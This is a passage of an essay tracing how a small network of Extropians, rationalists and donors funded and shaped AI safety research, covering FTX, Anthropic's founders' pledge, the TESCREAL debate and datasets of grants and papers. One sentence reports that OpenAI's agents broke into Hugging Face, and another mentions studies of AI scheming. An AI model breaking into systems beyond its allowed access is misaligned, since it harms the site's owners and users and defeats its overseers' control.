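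One cryptocurrency donor certainly came through effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX, took up the movement's ideas as a student, and in February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-run future, including AI safety. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it. That November FTX could not repay its customers, Beckstead and his staff resigned, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund had made grants for only nine months, and groups that had counted on its money had to look for other donors. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. FTX isn't on MIRI's list, so MIRI either received less than $500,000 from it or chose to leave it off.

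### The Anthropic founders' pledge

The next large source of money may be shares in an AI company. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values their combined stakes at $99 billion, based on the latest private share price.

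In November the company sold its first public shares at $83 each, and the value of the pledge rose to $112 billion. That is about 28 times the $4 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna had given to all causes through Open Philanthropy by late 2025. Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its shares for its own public benefit fund.

The founders are not bound to give any of it. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) points out that the sum depends on the share price and that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, Faisal (2026) adds that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

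AI safety will have to compete for the money. Pollard (2026) found in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities for global health and animal welfare were preparing to ask for a share of the new wealth. The founders were interested in giving before they started the company. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, recalls a car ride with Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which charities could do the most good. "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse," he joked. Many employees, who may also become large donors, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

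Alexander Berger, who now runs Open Philanthropy, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan saw a problem in this, because if more philanthropy comes from AI shares, the people who scrutinise AI companies will be better funded when those companies do well. Redwood Research, for example, depends on philanthropy, and OpenAI brought it in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

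The older donors may not be much protection against a fall in prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their money in AI, and asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. But share prices can collapse without the technology stopping, as they did for internet companies in 2000.

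## How far a small network shaped the field

Brian and Sabine Atkins supported one researcher on $24,000 a year. By 2026 Open Philanthropy expected to commit more than $1 billion in a single year. The later donors had much less to do with the Extropians, but some of their advisers came from the institutes that Extropians founded.

The table compares the six cases. Money counts as "inside" only if it came from someone who posted to the Extropians list or took part in an Extro conference.

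| Case | Personal tie | Funding tie | Shared venue | Strength of evidence | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute to 2005 | All three founders came from the list | The Atkinses paid the first fellowship | Extropians list, SL4 | Strong for the founding, weak for later donors | Inside until 2002, then mostly unknown |
| FHI | Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler | Martin, later Open Philanthropy | Oxford University | Strong for staff and grants, hearsay for the dinner with Martin | Outside, apart from anonymous donors |
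| Thiel's patronage | None known to the list | $725,000 in traceable gifts | Singularity Summit, 2010 dinner | Strong for the gifts, weak for the first introduction | Outside |
| Singularity Summit | Extropian or Foresight ties for 6 of 14 people in 2006, 2 of 18 in 2012 | Six co-sponsors in 2006, amounts unknown | The Summit itself | Strong for who spoke, uneven for who met | Mixed sponsors, then largely tickets |
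| Tallinn's giving | None to the list, but he met Yudkowsky in 2009 | Gifts to the Singularity Institute from 2010 | *Overcoming Bias* | Strong, from his own account and published grants | Outside |
| Larger donors | None known for the donors, several for their advisers | Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and FHI | LessWrong | Strong for Open Philanthropy, weak for cryptocurrency donors | Outside, apart from anonymous donors |

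Only the Singularity Institute clearly began with inside money, and that lasted about two years.

Most of these institutions depended on one or two donors at a time. Edwin Evans gave three-quarters of the money on the Singularity Institute's donor list for spring 2004. James Martin paid for FHI's first years, and Open Philanthropy later supplied most of its income. Such an institution can lose its main activity because of one household's finances, as the Singularity Institute almost did in 2002.

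A few people also made many of the known introductions. Yudkowsky won over Tallinn and reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Tallinn then persuaded Huw Price to take AI risk seriously, and later argued for putting Luke Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board. He also co-founded two institutes and sat on DeepMind's board.

The donors came to the cause in different ways, though. Martin was already planning to fund research on the future when Bostrom approached the university, and Tallinn started by reading a blog. Karnofsky spent years criticising the Singularity Institute before he directed any money to it. The donors also gave for different reasons. Tallinn wanted protection from technology, while Thiel had wanted it to advance faster and eventually broke with the institute for that reason.

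### The case that the network was decisive

The boldest claim of continuity comes from Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a vision of humans merging with technology and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes these as "a single entity extended across time", from the late 1980s to the present.

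Torres supports this by arguing that each movement expects technology to bring an extraordinarily good future, and that the people who shaped one movement often shaped the next. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but argues that it merged into its successors and passed on values such as perpetual progress and self-transformation. On this view, people who want to speed up AI and people who want to stop it disagree within a shared tradition. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces that tradition further back, to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

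DeepMind is probably the best example for this argument. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that the race to build general AI had two causes, profit and the TESCREAL ideologies, and asked why DeepMind had formed. Demis Hassabis had gone to transhumanist conferences, and Shane Legg had spoken at Singularity Summits. The financial history supports Torres, because Thiel supplied 70% of the company's initial funding when few investors wanted to fund AI.

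Jon Evans puts more weight on one person, the teenage Yudkowsky. *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023) collects Evans's seven-part history of the list's influence. Its first chapter traces the route from the list to AI risk "via Harry Potter", a reference to Yudkowsky's long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* supports this account, reporting that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including the fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field.

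*More Everything Forever* (Becker, 2025) examines what the wealthy found attractive. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel told the audience that anyone looking for ways to change the world could start with the science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s. His examples were the oceans, the deserts, outer space, robots, nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI. Becker points out that this reading list ends before the cyberpunk novelists, who asked how rich people might use technology to gain more power.

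Becker's example explains why a rich outsider would feel at home at a Summit. But it also suggests a different history from the one Torres tells. If Thiel and the Extropians had absorbed the same science fiction, they could have reached similar views separately, so the resemblance would not show that one influenced the other.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues studied how the community keeps itself going. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, hosted them during the research. They argue that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join a forum, take its career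 advice, and go to work at an AI company while still reading the forum's papers.

The lineage argument depends on a mechanism like this, in which each group of recruits trains the next, so the Extropians' influence could continue long after they had left. But the study closely describes one community and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it can't show whether this one is unusually closed. Climate scientists or development economists may recruit and advise their students in much the same way.

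These accounts make a stronger case together than separately. A donor from outside the network could still have to choose among people whom Yudkowsky or Bostrom had hired, taught or persuaded, as Tallinn found in 2009. If so, the network could have had great influence without owning much of the money.

### Replies to the lineage argument

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts that the term "TESCREAL" is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as a medieval peasant would see them. The peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to understand their arguments.

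Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism, just as a Democrat can believe in elections and reject most of what Republicans say. Brennan also thinks the quarrel between Torres and longtermists is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, whatever they think about the distant future.

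Gebru and Torres have partly allowed for this. According to Globaia's summary of their 2024 paper, not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. Their claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build general AI. This concession makes the argument fairer to individuals but harder to test, because a researcher who has never heard of the Extropians no longer counts as evidence against it.

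The definition of a "TESCREAList" creates another problem. Torres applies the word to anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, and gives Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as examples. But Torres also calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, so a person with one set of transhumanist views could count as linked to several ideologies. Neither Musk nor Altman has a known tie to the Extropians list, so including them shows a similar outlook but is weak evidence that their views descend from the list.

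R.U. Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine in the late 2000s, doubted the continuity because of his own experience. He told Torres that people in those circles mostly talked about living longer, and that he rarely came across the idea of sacrificing the living for trillions of future people. Torres said this sounded right and dated the change of emphasis to the 2000s. Torres also said that many transhumanists were not libertarians. When Sirius asked how many people in Silicon Valley accepted the whole bundle of ideas, Torres offered only a "strong suspicion" that they were surrounded by the same ideas.

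The lineage argument can also make old ties look current. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres calls MIRI "Thiel-funded" about a decade after Thiel's last clearly recorded gift. Thiel did fund MIRI, but he now complains about its views, and other donors have given it far more.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Three of the most eminent scientists who now warn about AI came from universities, and none is known to have been an Extropian. Some came to their concerns more independently of the network than others.

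Stuart Russell raised the question early, in a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) dates the section to 1994. Russell said he had included it because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about the matter. The Singularity Institute opened six years later, and at first it was trying to speed AI up.

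Twenty years later, according to *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell was riding the Paris Metro to choir practice one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when he thought that AI should support human experiences like that one. The following year he described a method to Quanta called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from how they behave. A household robot that saw its owner grind beans every morning and then look happy would learn that its owner values coffee.

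Russell had found the question himself, but by 2015 he was using Bostrom's work to explain it. When Quanta asked what worried him, he said that the community had gradually refined its arguments, and he illustrated the best of them with an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the planet into a junkyard of paperclips.

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's 2019 book before publication and understood the argument intellectually, but still believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that his research was good for society. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4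 then showed progress in reasoning. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio then signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes him as saying that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, before the "unexpected acceleration". Bengio can be linked to Bostrom through Russell, but by his own account he was persuaded by the new AI systems after the books had not been enough. The network helped in a more practical way, because an institute that Tallinn had co-founded had a letter ready for him to sign.

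Geoffrey Hinton's route seems to have been the most independent. According to Matuschak, he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In a talk at Cambridge that May, as Bengio summarises it, Hinton argued that a machine using only the principles of human intelligence would still become superhuman, because computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. The argument compares two kinds of hardware, and people can follow it without holding transhumanist views.

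Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies were listed after them. Hinton and Bengio's signatures gave the cause a standing in computer science that Yudkowsky and Bostrom never had.

### Whom the histories leave out

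Evans and Torres both start with people who became important and work backwards. This makes the Extropians list look extraordinarily powerful, because they consider only the few members who succeeded.

At least seven people from the list or its conferences later founded or held a position at the Singularity Institute or FHI: the two Atkinses, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler and Hanson. Even if all seven posted to the list, they make up about 0.35% of the roughly 2,000 authors in its public archive. Many of those authors may have posted only once or twice, so the 360 paid-up members of 1995 may be a better comparison. Seven would be about 2% of that group.

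All three founders of the Singularity Institute came from the list, but almost nobody on the list founded anything of the kind. Only the second fact indicates how likely a member was to end up working on AI risk.

Even one in 300 could be a high rate, since hardly anyone in the 1990s went on to do this work. To find out, a historian could take a random sample of people who posted in 1997, trace what they did over the next twenty years, and do the same for another technical mailing list of the time. If the Extropians produced many more founders of AI institutes, that would suggest the list either influenced its members or attracted people already likely to do such work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence about what members believed when they joined.

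The histories are also selective about ideas. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* reports that the Extropians called tax extortion, treated the US Food and Drug Administration as their "greatest enemy", and planned an offshore society under names such as Extropolis. Someone writing a history of tax resistance or drug regulation could use the same archive and focus on different people.

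Hindsight also affects which of the famous people seem important. In 2025 Cade Metz of *The New York Times* was writing a book about the ideology behind the AI companies. He discussed it with Zack Davis, a longtime member of the LessWrong community, who published their exchanges. Davis asked why Metz was writing about Yudkowsky's influence and not Kurzweil's. He thought Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning had seemed credible to people who knew science and technology well, whereas Kurzweil's promises of immortality sounded like religion. In a later conversation with Metz and Davis, Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, said that Kurzweil had once been the big name. Vassar thought Yudkowsky's reputation had since risen much faster than his record of correct predictions justified.

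A writer in 2006 would very likely have put Kurzweil at the centre of this history, with Yudkowsky as a minor figure on the same programme.

Metz also told Davis that he could "recognize what someone is going to do" from how close they were to the ideology. To test this claim, Metz would have to write down his predictions in advance and count the failures as well as the successes, which he can't do in a history that begins with the successes.

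### Counting organisations, grants and papers

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* takes a more systematic approach, with a dataset of 323 sourced events involving 129 people and organisations from 2005 to June 2026. It has only five events up to 2012 that are not about money: the foundings of FHI, MIRI, DeepMind, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

Four of the five organizations belong to the network. Extropians founded FHI and MIRI, MIRI created the Center for Applied Rationality, and Thiel provided most of DeepMind's first funding. The fifth, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has no documented tie to the six cases. On this evidence, the early field was as concentrated as the lineage argument implies, although five is a very small sample.

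From 2024 to mid-2026 the dataset has 82 events apart from grants, and Anthropic, the most prominent organisation, accounts for nine of them. People founded 24 organisations in 2024 alone. Work on foundations and long-term strategy, the speciality of MIRI and FHI, fell from 67% of events up to 2013 to 6% in the latest period. The compiler warns that recent years are better covered, so the totals exaggerate the growth. The change in the proportions is more reliable, though it could also reflect what the compiler looked for.

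The starting date also affects who is included. The dataset begins in 2005, with a philosopher opening an institute at Oxford. It gives the same year for MIRI's founding, because it treats the Singularity Institute as having turned to AI risk then. It therefore leaves out the Extropians, the Atkinses and the early work on friendly AI. Evans starts earlier, with a teenager joining a mailing list.

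The dataset also lists $763.6 million in individual grants. Open Philanthropy gave 23% of this, the British government's AI Security Institute 21% and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund 19%. Government bodies gave about 44%, and the compiler concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

That conclusion is doubtful. The dataset lists $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy over the whole period, but Open Philanthropy reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025 alone. Some of the difference must come from definitions, and some from grants the compiler missed. Among the five private funders in the 2026 guide for grant-seekers, Open Philanthropy supplied 76% of the money in 2025 and was due to supply 58% in 2026. Private funding is still highly concentrated, although the dominant donor has no known connection to the Extropians.

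In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased systems. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords about safety and 102 about ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, and the map includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

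One study found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, which suggests that a fairly small group connected the two camps. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the camps. However, 51% of the authors mapped had keywords from both fields in their work, so the camps are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

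This is good evidence of a divide between safety and ethics, but it doesn't test the Extropians' influence. The study counts a paper by someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky the same as one by his former employee. It also leaves out preprints and online forums, where much of the older network publishes. It found 9,634 authors whose conference papers matched only the safety keywords, which does show how large the field has become. Roytburg and Miller name Bostrom and Yudkowsky when they describe the origins of AI safety, but that is their reading of the literature, not a result of the network analysis.

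### Who was first, who paid and who persuaded

Arguments about the network often treat early warnings, money and persuasion as if they were the same thing.

Others warned about AI before the Extropians did. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance came nearer. Russell's textbook also came before the Singularity Institute. The institute has a better claim to have been the first to pay someone to work on the problem full-time.

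Outsiders gained control of the money almost immediately. People from the network advised them, and some of MIRI's leaders helped choose recipients for Tallinn's fund, but advisers could not simply direct money to their friends. Some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers knew MIRI well but still judged its research harshly, and most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to groups other than MIRI and FHI.

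Grants are also only one influence on what researchers study. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has attracted a surge of interest that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. The *Genealogy* dataset includes only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but 657 papers on the subject from 2025. If both figures are roughly right, AI companies' own research and reputation probably mattered more than the grants. Anthropic has several ties to the older network, but it pays its researchers as a business.

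The network shaped the field most clearly by persuading people, at least in the first generation. Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn, *Superintelligence* influenced Musk, and many safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing brought them into the field. Some might have come anyway, but later, once the technology improved, as Bengio did. Between 2000 and 2015, there were few other places where a young person could read about the problem at length. The network's influence is less clear after 2022, because anyone could use ChatGPT and form an opinion without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

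### Fast decisions and few outside checks

A small group of patrons could act quickly on a subject that few universities or companies would work on. The Atkinses could pay Yudkowsky without a committee's approval, and Thiel decided to back DeepMind at a first meeting. Academic funders usually wait for a track record, so the early work that creates one needs money from elsewhere.

Researchers still value this speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

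The convenience of working with people you already know also keeps a network closed. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A typical answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Many of them post instead on LessWrong, where readers are quick and well informed but tend to share their assumptions. Transformer describes a paper that compares current studies of scheming by AI systems with the ape language research of 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what their animals did. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the AI studies.

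Funding and personal relationships overlap too. METR, a leading tester of AI models, grew out of an organisation whose founder is married to a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Transformer, which published this criticism of the network, discloses that it gets most of its own money from Open Philanthropy, the network's largest donor.

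The 2009 theft at the Singularity Institute and its failure to consult its advisers show what can happen without outside checks. The institute was sixteen years old before Open Philanthropy arranged a detailed technical review of its research. Karnofsky's public criticism on LessWrong in 2012 led to improvements, so the community was open to criticism when someone made the effort to offer it. But by then the institute had relied mainly on its own supporters' judgement for twelve years.

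FHI had many more checks than MIRI, because other Oxford academics had a say in its appointments and its researchers had to write for people who didn't already agree with them. This probably helped Bostrom reach scientists like Russell. But Oxford eventually closed FHI, while MIRI, which had no faculty to answer to, is still operating.
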